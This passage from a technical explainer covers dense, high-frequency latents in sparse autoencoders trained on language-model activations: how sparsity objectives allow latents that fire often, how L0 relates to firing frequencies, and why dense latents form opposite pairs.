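# Dense and high-frequency latents in sparse autoencoders

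## What is a dense latent?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to express the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, as sums of a few learned directions. Each direction belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent. Most latents activate on a tiny share of the text the model reads. One might respond to legal citations, another to the names of bridges. A few activate on a tenth of all text, or even half of it, and these are called dense or high-frequency latents. Researchers often can't tell what dense latents respond to, and they disagree about whether these latents are a by-product of the method or accurately reflect the model.

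### The vector and its reconstruction

Transformer language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds the update to it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

The individual numbers in such a vector are hard to interpret, as are neurons, which tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A common explanation is that the model represents more features (properties or internal signals) than it has neurons, and represents each one as a direction in the vector space rather than with its own neuron. An SAE is meant to recover those directions. It is usually trained on the residual stream at one point, such as after layer 12, but some are trained on the output of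 a single component within a layer.

Call the vector $\mathbf{x}$, with $n$ numbers in it, and let the SAE have $M$ latents, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the two halves of the SAE as

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

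The first half is the encoder. For latent $i$ it takes the dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with that latent's encoder vector (row $i$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$) and adds a bias. The result is the latent's pre-activation. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ then turns the pre-activation into an activation $f_i$, which is either zero or positive. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each latent's decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ (column $i$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$) by its activation and adds everything up:

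$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

The decoder vectors together make up the dictionary. The decoder bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is the same on every token, so it could replace any latent that fired on every token at one fixed strength. A dense latent therefore improves the reconstruction only through variation in its activation.

Training reduces the reconstruction error, the squared distance $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$ between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Because this error depends on the scale of the activations, researchers often divide it by the error of always guessing the average vector, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained. They can also replace $\mathbf{x}$ with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ in the running model and measure how much worse its next-token predictions become.

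An SAE with more latents than dimensions could reach a low reconstruction error by keeping a large part of its latents on at once and copying the vector through, without explaining anything. So every design also forces the activations to be sparse, though different designs do this in different ways.

### Five ways to enforce sparsity

The standard early SAEs use the ReLU function, which sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They are trained with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of all activations, times a coefficient, to the loss. This penalises how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires, so the trained SAE's activations are too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Gated SAEs keep an L1 penalty but compute which latents fire separately from how strongly they fire.

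TopK SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the $K$ largest pre-activations on each token, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses embeddings of pixels instead of tokens, describes it as keeping the $B \cdot k$ largest values across $B$ inputs. One input can therefore use more than $k$ latents and another fewer.

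JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$. Pre-activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. The sparsity penalty depends only on the number of active latents, not how strongly they activate. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, contrasts these per-latent thresholds with BatchTopK, which uses one threshold for the whole SAE.

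All five limit activity summed over the dictionary, and none of them caps how often any one latent may fire.

### Firing frequency and L0

A latent fires on a token when its activation there is above zero. Its firing frequency, or density, is the share of tokens on which it fires. A barely positive activation counts as much as a large one, so the same underlying signal could give a higher frequency in one SAE than in another, depending on the SAE's design. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a direction whose pre-activation is low, but not always negative, when the corresponding feature is absent. A plain ReLU lets some of these low values through as false positives, whereas a JumpReLU threshold can screen them out.

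L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token, and it is the usual measure of an SAE's sparsity. It is tied to the firing frequencies by a simple identity. Write $p_i$ for the firing frequency of latent $i$, and let $\mathbf{1}[f_i > 0]$ equal one when the latent fires and zero when it does not. Then

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[f_i>0]\Big] = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f_i>0]\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i.$$

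L0, the average number of latents active per token, equals the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. Both can be computed from a grid with one row per token, one column per latent, and a tick wherever a latent fires. Each row total is the number of latents active on that token, and each column total is the number of times that latent fires. The row totals and the column totals both add up to the total number of ticks. Dividing that number by the number of tokens therefore gives both L0 and the sum of the frequencies, even if the latents don't fire independently.

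The mean firing frequency is therefore $L_0/M$. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents and $K = 32$ whose average activation fraction was 32/4,096, or about 0.78%, as expected.

Now take an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 70. The mean frequency is 70/16,384, about 0.43%. A latent that fires on 10% of tokens fires more than twenty times as often as the average latent. How far it stands out depends on both the width and the L0 of the SAE, as simple division shows:

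| Latents | L0 | Mean firing frequency | A 10% latent, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 70 | 0.43% | 23 times |
| 16,384 | 100 | 0.61% | 16 times |
| 131,072 | 70 | 0.053% | 187 times |

These are realistic sizes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses Gemma Scope SAEs with the width in the first two rows, choosing the one with an L0 nearest 100 at each layer. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* have the width in the last row.

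The identity also limits the number of dense latents. Each latent that fires 10% of the time adds 0.1 to L0, so an SAE with an L0 of 70 can have at most 700 of them, and only if no other latent ever fires.

### The right-hand tail

The mean doesn't show how widely firing frequencies vary, so papers on SAEs usually include a histogram of the number of latents in each frequency range. The horizontal axis is normally logarithmic because the frequencies span many orders of magnitude. "Dead" latents, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues define as those that fire on fewer than one token in ten million, are at the far left. Most latents are in the middle, and the dense latents are at the end of the tail on the right.

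Few latents are dense. In the 131,000-latent SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained, fewer than 0.06% of latents (fewer than 80) fired on more than a tenth of tokens.

Some variation in how often latents fire is expected, because some subjects come up in text more often than others. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, reflects this by giving its features base firing probabilities from 0.05% to 40%. The most common ones are therefore dense by any of the usual definitions. For a real model, nobody has a list of the true features to compare against.

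### Where to draw the line

No mathematical threshold defines when a latent is dense. Most papers use a cutoff of 10% of tokens, including *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), the fullest study of the subject so far. That paper also uses 20% when comparing layers, because the pattern it describes was clearer at that threshold, and singles out latents above 30% when discussing geometry.

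The choice of threshold can change how SAE types compare. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, Gated SAEs had fewer than JumpReLU or TopK SAEs. With a 1% threshold, Gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at the less sparse settings.

Frequency also depends on the text. A latent that responds to program code will look dense on a code repository and almost never fire on novels. Sun and colleagues took their frequencies for Gemma Scope from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts data on SAE latents. They trained their own TopK SAEs on OpenWebText but measured those frequencies on 100 million tokens of C4, a large corpus of web text. A latent with a frequency near the 10% threshold on one corpus could easily fall on the other side of it on another.

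Measured frequencies and L0 also depend on whether the first token is counted. Many models use a special marker at the start of every text, and the activations there are often unlike those anywhere else. Rajamanoharan and colleagues left such markers out when they measured frequencies over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Counting them makes little difference to which latents are labelled dense, since a latent that fired only on the start marker would have a frequency of about 0.1% on sequences of that length and 0.8% on sequences of 128 tokens. The effect on L0 can be larger. If a thousand latents fired only on the start marker, counting it would add about 1 to L0 on the long sequences and nearly 8 on the short ones. L0 values from different papers may therefore not be directly comparable.

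### The puzzle

Sparsity is meant to make each latent represent something specific. In the example with 16,384 latents, a latent of average frequency fires on about one token in 234, and we can reasonably hope that those tokens have something in common. A latent at 50% fires on half of all tokens, and whatever they share is unlikely to be a topic or anything else with an obvious name.

People usually interpret a latent by looking for what the passages on which it fires most strongly have in common. With dense latents this often fails. In a June 2024 research update, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly of Anthropic described dozens of latents with densities above 10% in one of their SAEs as "largely uninterpretable". Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also wrote, in a note on methods for removing such latents, that they often seem uninterpretable. Cunningham and Conerly pointed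 out that these latents have a larger than average effect on the reconstruction, so they can't simply be ignored.

Either training produces dense latents that do not correspond to anything, or the model contains signals that are present most of the time and are hard to interpret from their top-activating examples.

### Dates and names

Sun and colleagues cite two early reports of dense latents. Anthropic's June 2024 update, which compared TopK and Gated SAEs with standard ones, called them "high density features", and *Jumping Ahead*, which followed in July, called them "very high frequency features". Latents were usually called "features" at the time. Google DeepMind's note on removing dense latents dates from 2025.

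Brian Chen and Josh Batson wrote in Anthropic's April 2025 *Circuits Updates*, in a section called "Interpretable dense features", that their team had often assumed dense activations were noise. On 2 May they added a note saying that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had pointed them to two recent papers, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* by Sun and colleagues and *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* by Stolfo and colleagues. Both papers are from the workshop on sparsity in language models at ICLR 2025.

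The two groups then worked together on *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, with Xiaoqing Sun and Alessandro Stolfo as equal first authors. It came out in June 2025 and appeared at NeurIPS that year. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which cites it, examines a different complication, extremely large values in a few dimensions of the activation vector at a few token positions.

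## Why does training allow latents that fire so often?

None of the usual training objectives limits how often any one latent may fire. A latent that fires on half of all tokens can therefore lower the training loss if it reduces the reconstruction error enough each time. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues make the first of these points in their 2025 note.

### An L0 penalty depends only on the mean

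The loss for a JumpReLU SAE is usually the reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the number of latents that fire, where $\lambda$ is a coefficient that the researcher chooses. Since L0 is the sum of the firing frequencies, the average penalty over a batch of tokens is

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat p_i \;=\; \lambda M\,\bar p,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the share of the batch's tokens on which latent $i$ fires and $\bar p$ is the mean of those shares. The number of latents $M$ doesn't change during training, so the penalty is proportional to the mean of the frequency histogram. The spread of the histogram has no effect on it.

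An SAE with 16,384 latents has an L0 of 70 if every latent fires on 0.43% of tokens. It also has an L0 of 70 if 100 latents fire on half of all tokens, which adds 50, and the other 16,284 fire on about 0.12% of tokens, which adds the remaining 20. The penalty is $70\lambda$ in both cases. Smith and colleagues note that a very similar argument applies to TopK SAEs. In a TopK SAE, $K$ latents fire on each token, so the frequencies add up to $K$ however unevenly the firings are distributed among the latents.

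It isn't obvious that how firing is spread across latents should matter. Smith and colleagues went on to try a penalty that also grows with the square of each latent's frequency, and one reader called this ad hoc in a comment on the note. The reader argued that the standard penalty at least relates to something well defined, the length of the description needed to record the activations.

Dense latents actually look cheap by that measure. Recording whether a latent with frequency $p$ fired takes an average of

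$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per token. At a frequency of 50% this is 1 bit per token, or 2 bits per firing. At 0.43% it is only 0.04 bits per token, but that comes to about 9.3 bits per firing. (Recording how strongly the latent fired takes extra bits in both cases.) An L0 penalty assigns the same cost to every firing, so it is harder on dense latents, relative to rare ones, than a penalty based on description length would be.

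### What a firing costs and what it saves

A penalty that does not depend on the spread allows dense latents, but a dense latent still has to reduce the reconstruction error. This reduction is easy to calculate for a given token.

Suppose latent $i$ has a decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ of length one and fires with activation $f_i$. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be what the bias and the other latents leave unexplained. The squared error is $\|\mathbf{r}\|^2$ without the latent and $\|\mathbf{r}-f_i\mathbf{d}_i\|^2$ with it, so the firing saves

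$$\Delta_i = \|\mathbf{r}\|^2-\|\mathbf{r}-f_i\mathbf{d}_i\|^2 = 2f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{r})-f_i^2 .$$

A latent reduces the error most when its activation equals the component of $\mathbf{r}$ along its decoder vector, $f_i=\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}$. The reduction is then $f_i^2$, so a latent that fires twice as strongly reduces the error four times as much.

With an L0 penalty, the same firing adds $\lambda$ to the loss. If the latent fires on a share $p_i$ of tokens and saves $\bar\Delta_i$ on average when it does, its net effect on the expected loss is

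$$-\,p_i\,(\bar\Delta_i-\lambda).$$

A latent lowers the loss whenever its average reduction in reconstruction error per firing exceeds the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. Its firing frequency scales the net effect on the loss but can't change its sign, so the same condition applies whether the latent fires on one token in a million or on every other token.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive a similar condition for the threshold $\theta_i$, above which a JumpReLU latent fires. Let $\pi_i$ be the latent's pre-activation, $\rho_i$ the probability density of its pre-activations, and $\mathbf{e}$ the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The derivative of the expected loss is then

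$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i}=\rho_i(\theta_i)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[s_i\,\big|\,\pi_i=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big),\qquad s_i=2\theta_i\,(\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is how much a firing right at the threshold reduces the error. If these borderline firings reduce the error by more than $\lambda$ on average, gradient descent lowers the threshold and the latent fires more often. If they reduce it by less, the threshold rises. The density affects only the size of the gradient, and the latent's overall frequency doesn't appear in it.

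In this training method, the L0 penalty affects only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder vectors are trained only to reconstruct the activations, as in TopK SAEs, so the penalty does not directly make a dense latent's direction more specific.

The argument so far holds the rest of the SAE fixed, but other latents can compete with a dense one. Suppose that on some tokens the activation has 20 units along a common direction and 15 along a rarer one at right angles to it. Two latents can reconstruct this if both fire. A single latent pointing along the combination can reconstruct it by firing with strength 25, which is sparser under any of the objectives. But that latent works only where the two directions occur in the same ratio, and an SAE would need a separate latent for every such combination. When a common direction occurs alongside thousands of others, it is usually more efficient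 to give it its own latent.

### Strong, frequent latents under each objective

An L1 penalty adds $\lambda_1 f_i$ to the loss for each firing, so stronger firings are penalized more. For example, suppose that over 1,000 tokens, a rare latent fires on 5 tokens with strength 5 and a dense latent fires on 500 tokens with strength 20. If the L0 penalty is $\lambda=10$ per firing and $\lambda_1=2$, both penalties add 10 to the loss for a firing of strength 5. Suppose also that each firing reduces the reconstruction error by the square of its strength.

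| | Rare latent | Dense latent |
|---|---|---|
| Firings | 5 | 500 |
| Total error saved | 125 | 200,000 |
| L0 penalty | 50 | 5,000 |
| L1 penalty | 50 | 20,000 |
| L0 penalty as a share of the saving | 40% | 2.5% |
| L1 penalty as a share of the saving | 40% | 10% |

The dense latent lowers the loss under both penalties, but it costs four times as much under L1. The extra cost comes entirely from its strength. An L1 penalty is as indifferent to frequency as an L0 penalty, and it discourages dense latents only to the extent that they are also strong. (It would also shrink each activation by $\lambda_1/2$, or 1 in this example, which the table ignores.)

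The L0 penalty discourages weak firings more than L1 does. With these coefficients, a firing of strength 2 could reduce the reconstruction error by at most 4 but would add an L0 penalty of 10, so it would raise the loss. Under L1, the activation would shrink to 1, which would reduce the error by 3 and add a penalty of 2, so the loss would still fall by 1.

TopK SAEs have no explicit sparsity penalty, but a latent that fires takes one of the $K$ places from another latent. Suppose the weakest of the $K$ active latents would have reduced the reconstruction error by 25, and a dense latent that takes its place reduces it by 400. The lost reduction of 25 doesn't grow with the dense latent's own strength, so TopK resembles the L0 penalty here. Dense latents may fire even more easily on simple tokens. If fewer than $K$ latents are enough to describe a token, a dense latent can take one of the remaining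 places and displace almost nothing useful. BatchTopK largely prevents this because it can use the spare places on other tokens in the batch.

None of these objectives favours a latent that fires on every token if the decoder bias can supply part of its output. Suppose a signal has strength 15 on half of all tokens and 25 on the rest. A latent could fire on every token with those strengths. Adding 15 units of the same direction to the decoder bias gives an identical reconstruction, and the latent then needs to fire only on the stronger half of the tokens, with strength 10.

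### Dense latents by SAE type

Published counts mostly fit this account. Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted dense latents in SAEs trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B after layers 9, 20 and 31. Gated SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, had the fewest latents that fired more than 10% of the time. JumpReLU SAEs had about as many dense latents as TopK SAEs, or fewer, at every layer and threshold. Dense latents made up less than 0.06% of all latents, even in the SAEs with the highest L0. In June 2024, Cunningham and Conerly at Anthropic had already found that TopK SAEs tend to have more high-frequency latents than Gated SAEs.

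Gated SAEs are mathematically equivalent to JumpReLU SAEs when the two parts of their encoder share weights, so the difference in the number of dense latents must come from training. The L1 penalty isn't necessarily the cause, since Gated SAEs also need an auxiliary loss, and one of the two versions in the comparison periodically reinitialised its dead latents.

L1 penalizes weak firings only lightly, which could also explain why Gated SAEs had considerably more latents above 1% than JumpReLU SAEs at the less sparse settings. This is a guess based on the arithmetic above, and the counts are not a test of it.

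SAEs with fewer dense latents may reconstruct activations less accurately. Gated SAEs had worse reconstruction than JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that Gated SAEs could already be close to the best reconstruction possible without high-frequency latents. If that's right, at least some of the advantage of JumpReLU SAEs comes from their dense latents.

SAEs with the same L0 can have very different distributions of latent firing frequency. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of SAE trained on GPT-2 small, all with an L0 of 32. The first was an ordinary TopK SAE. The second, a gradient SAE, also keeps $K$ latents per token, but chooses them partly by their estimated effect on the model's next-token loss. The third, an end-to-end SAE, learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities instead of its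 activations.

Gradient SAEs had fewer latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens than TopK or end-to-end SAEs did, but more that fired on over 10%. Their median firing frequency was 0.24%, compared with 0.43% for TopK and 1.10% for end-to-end SAEs. The selection rule might explain the extra latents above 10%, because a latent with a large effect on the output can be selected on many tokens even when its activation is modest.

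The medians come from a sample of latents, and at least one of them looks too high for a whole dictionary. If half of an SAE's latents fire on at least 1.10% of tokens and its L0 is 32, it can have at most $32/(0.5\times0.011)$, or about 5,800, latents. The SAEs in the paper's reconstruction comparisons across L0 values had 15,360. Dead latents don't explain the difference, since only 29% of the end-to-end SAE's latents were dead at this L0. The sample may have over-represented frequent latents.

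### More firings, more dense latents

With a lower $\lambda$ or a higher $K$, training favors firing a latent even when it reduces reconstruction error by less, so more directions get latents that fire often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the share of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens fell close to zero in their sparsest SAEs. All the SAEs in that comparison had an L0 below 100, which is small compared with the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B's residual stream.

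*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes how an SAE could learn the $K$ directions that explain the most variance and use all of them on every token, much as principal component analysis does. As L0 (here $K$) approaches the dimension $d$ of the activations, this becomes competitive with using each latent sparsely. The paper tests for such solutions by measuring the average density of the $d$ densest latents, where $d$ is 768 for GPT-2 small. It plots this average divided by L0. Because L0 is the sum of all the latents' frequencies, multiplying the plotted ratio by $d$ gives the share of all firings that come from those latents.

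In some settings, SAEs with many dense latents appeared from about $K=256$, and especially at $K=512$. At 512, the reconstruction error also became much less sensitive to the number of latents, as one would expect if a fixed set of directions accounted for most of the reconstruction. These values of $K$ are a third and two-thirds of the model's dimension, whereas the L0 of the Gemma SAEs was under 3% of their model's dimension. The few dozen dense latents in an ordinary SAE therefore probably don't mean that it has switched to this kind of solution. They look more like a few directions that are useful enough to justify frequent firing even under strong pressure towards sparsity.

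There is less evidence about width. The saving per firing doesn't depend directly on the number of latents, so a wider dictionary should keep its strong dense latents and add mostly rare ones. This would reduce the share of dense latents without changing their number much. But it also has room for more of the combined latents described earlier, which could replace some dense ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used only one width, so their counts can't separate the two effects. In the GPT-2 experiments, an SAE with only 2,048 latents and $K=256$ seemed to fall between the sparse and dense regimes.

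### When L0 is too low or too high

Lowering L0 until the dense latents disappear may not improve the SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE with too low an L0 learns the wrong directions, and that latents for frequent features are affected most.

They first used artificial data with known features. In one experiment, 50 features had firing probabilities that fell steadily from 34.5% to 5%, so 41 were dense by the 10% standard. The true L0 (the average number of features active at once) was 11 by their count. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 18, it still learned many correct latents, but others mixed features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, especially those that tracked high-frequency features.

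A smaller experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso shows how this happens. It used five features that each fired 40% of the time, one of which tended to fire together with each of the other four. They started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, slightly below the true value of 2. The latents for the other four features each absorbed part of the fifth feature's direction. When an SAE can use too few latents per input, a latent that includes part of a feature that often fires with its own gives a better average reconstruction than one that represents only its own feature. In the 50-feature experiment, the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features and restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88.

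An SAE may therefore have few dense latents either because the model has few frequent features or because a low L0 has spread those features across many narrower latents. Either could explain why the sparsest Gemma SAEs have almost no dense latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify text, worked best at an L0 of around 200. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100. Raising L0, as they advise, relaxes the sparsity constraint, which should also allow more dense latents.

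A single L0 may not suit the whole dictionary either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B onto the decoder vectors of a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750. The projections clustered more tightly around zero than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing, but there was also a large hump above 10. They suspect that some latents fired too often and others too rarely. Both errors can occur in one SAE because L0 fixes only the average firing frequency across latents. JumpReLU SAEs, which can adjust each latent's threshold separately, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at sparse probing when L0 was high.

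## Why do dense latents come in opposite pairs?

Many dense latents are paired with another latent whose decoder vector points in almost exactly the opposite direction. This happens mainly because a latent's activation can't be negative, so a latent can add its decoder vector to the reconstruction but never subtract it. Representing a signal that varies in both directions along a line therefore takes either two latents with opposite decoder vectors, or one latent and a decoder bias that shifts the starting point to the low end of the signal's range.

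### A signal with four values

Suppose a signal lies along a unit vector $\mathbf{d}$ and takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often. A single latent with decoder vector $\mathbf{d}$ and no shift can reconstruct 1 and 3 but not the negative values, which leaves a mean squared error of 2.5.

An opposite pair solves this with latent A, with decoder vector $\mathbf{d}$, and latent B, with decoder vector $-\mathbf{d}$. Alternatively, the decoder bias can add $-3\mathbf{d}$ on every token, and a single latent can make up the difference.

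| Signal | Pair: latent A | Pair: latent B | Single latent, bias at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| **Mean number active** | 1 (A and B together) | | 0.75 |
| **Mean activation size** | 2 (A and B together) | | 3 |

The pair and the shifted latent both reconstruct the signal perfectly. The shifted latent is active on fewer tokens, so an L0 penalty favours it, but it has to fire more strongly, so an L1 penalty favours the pair.

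The shifted latent has a lower count only because the bias alone reconstructs the signal when it is exactly −3, so nothing needs to fire. A pair can do the same. If the bias supplies $-\mathbf{d}$, latent A fires with strengths 2 and 4 on the two highest values, latent B fires with strength 2 on the lowest, and neither fires at −1. The pair then has a mean active count of 0.75 and a mean activation size of 2. A pair can always do at least as well as a shifted single latent, because the partner can stay off, but it takes up one more place in the dictionary.

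### When many values lie near zero

Real signals rarely equal the bias exactly, so with a plain ReLU, one latent of the pair would fire on nearly every token, even where the signal is negligible. A firing threshold prevents this, and it helps the pair much more than the shifted latent.

Suppose the example has four more tokens, two with a value of −0.1 and two with 0.1. With the bias at zero and a threshold of 0.5, neither latent in the pair fires on them, which adds only 0.005 to the mean squared error. One of the two fires on each of the original four tokens. The shifted latent has to fire on seven of the eight tokens, because a value near zero is about 3 units above its bias. If it didn't fire on a new token, the reconstruction there would be −3 and the squared error about 9. The pair now has both a lower mean active count (0.5 against 0.875) and a lower mean activation size (1 against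 3).

The same reasoning gives a general rule for an L0 penalty of $\lambda$ per firing. If both latents are available and the bias supplies $b$ units along $\mathbf{d}$, a token with signal $x$ costs at best

$$\min\big((x-b)^2,\ \lambda\big),$$

since the SAE either accepts the error or pays for one firing. The best bias is therefore wherever the values are most tightly clustered. If they cluster in the middle of the range, there are tokens to reconstruct on both sides and the SAE needs a pair. If they cluster at the low end, as they do for a feature that is usually absent, one latent is enough.

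The two densest latents in GPT-2 small, for example, may leave a gap in the middle. In the layer 8 SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, one fires more strongly later in the text and is active on about 40% of tokens, while the other fires more strongly earlier and is active on about 35%. Both appear to be cut off at low values, probably by TopK. If they are two halves of one position signal and never overlap, neither fires on the remaining quarter of tokens.

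### The optimum under an L1 penalty

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, solves the one-dimensional case exactly for an L1 penalty. The optimum never needs more than two latents, and when there are two, their decoder vectors are opposite. The penalty's effect on the bias explains why. If reconstruction is nearly perfect, the total activation of a pair is the distance between the signal and the bias, and the median minimises the average distance. (In the four-value example, any bias between −1 and 1 gives the minimum of 2.)

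If the signal sits at its minimum on more than half of tokens, the median is also the minimum, so nothing lies below the bias and one latent is enough. Otherwise the optimum is an opposite pair. Most sparse features are absent from most tokens, which is one reason to expect pairs among dense latents in particular.

Dorrell also found that a cluster of unusually large values wouldn't justify a third latent. A third latent pointing the same way would have to fire just as strongly, so it wouldn't reduce the sparsity penalty. In a two-dimensional test with data arranged in a cross, an SAE with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm.

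With the bias at the median, neither latent in a pair can fire on more than half of tokens. Dorrell links this to reports that dense latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. But the result is for an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty, and some of the SAEs in those reports are JumpReLU or TopK models, whose training doesn't pull the bias towards the median. The threshold argument above also explains the pairs in these models, but the 50% limit doesn't apply to them.

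### Measuring how opposite two latents are

Sun and colleagues measure pairing with an antipodality score. Let $\mathbf{w}_i$ be the encoder vector of latent $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its decoder vector. The score is

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\Big(\cos(\mathbf{w}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)\cdot\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\Big),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. For each latent, the score is the largest product of encoder and decoder similarity with any other latent. Multiplying the two means that a score above 0.9 requires both similarities to be larger than 0.9 in magnitude.

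Two negative numbers have a positive product, but so do two positive ones. A high score could therefore mean that the dictionary contains two nearly identical latents:

| Relationship | Encoder similarity | Decoder similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | −0.95 | −0.95 | 0.90 |
| Duplicates | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| One latent cancels the other | 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.90 |

Sun and colleagues argue that duplicate latents would be redundant, and checked for them in an appendix. For each latent, they found the encoder similarity with the largest magnitude, positive or negative, and did the same for the decoder. The antipodality score approached 1 only when both similarities were close to −1, so the high scores come from opposite pairs.

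The score rises strongly with firing frequency. Most dense latents score above 0.9, particularly those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. Sun and colleagues found the same trend in TopK SAEs trained on layer 11 of GPT-2 small and layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and in a Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE at layer 16. The pairs are therefore not specific to one type of SAE or one model.

Some dense latents have no close opposite. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, about a fifth of the dense latents promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter, and their antipodality scores vary widely. The letter latents that Sun and colleagues list as dense fire on 11% to 16% of tokens. Some letter latents might be unpaired because one latent is enough to represent a signal that is either present or absent.

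### Paired latents don't fire together

According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, most high-frequency latents have an opposite partner that they never fire with. This is easy to derive for an exact pair. Suppose the encoder vectors are $\mathbf{w}$ and $-\mathbf{w}$, with biases $b_1$ and $b_2$. The pre-activations are

$$\pi_1=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_1,\qquad \pi_2=-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_2,$$

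and they add up to $b_1+b_2$ on every token. Both latents can exceed their thresholds only if $b_1+b_2$ is greater than $\theta_1+\theta_2$. As long as the biases are low enough, the two never overlap.

If the two latents in an opposite pair never fire on the same token, their frequencies add up to at most 100%, so the pair contributes at most 1 to the average L0. For example, a pair whose latents fire on 40% and 35% of tokens contributes 0.75.

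### Does one latent cancel the other's mistakes?

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that the ten densest latents in its GPT-2 small SAEs often included two whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity close to −1. The less dense of the two always seemed uninterpretable. The paper conjectures that these pairs result from a failure of optimization, in which the less dense latent cancels spurious activations of the denser one.

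To cancel a spurious activation, the second latent has to fire on the same token as the first. If latent A wrongly adds 5 units of $\mathbf{d}$, latent B has to add 5 units of $-\mathbf{d}$ on that token. This is hard to reconcile with pairs that never fire together. A cancelling latent also has to respond to some of the same activations as the latent it corrects, so their encoder vectors should not be nearly opposite. Cancellation would best match the last row of the table above, where the product is strongly negative, but Sun and colleagues found products close to 1.

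The pairs don't look like a failure of optimization either. Dorrell's pair is the exact optimum under an L1 penalty, and the threshold argument gives a reason why training would favor pairs under an L0 penalty or TopK.

The later evidence doesn't rule out cancellation in the original SAEs, because Sun and colleagues used SAEs from layer 11 of GPT-2 small rather than layer 8. Still, the original paper's conjecture rested on decoder similarity and on the less dense latent being uninterpretable, and an ordinary signed signal would produce that similarity without any cancellation.

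It could also produce the second. The less dense latent fires on whatever lies below the bias, and those inputs may share only a low value on the signal. In other pairs, both latents seem to carry information. Sun and colleagues describe pairs in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B where the active latent often switches when the text changes topic.

### Latents that can be negative

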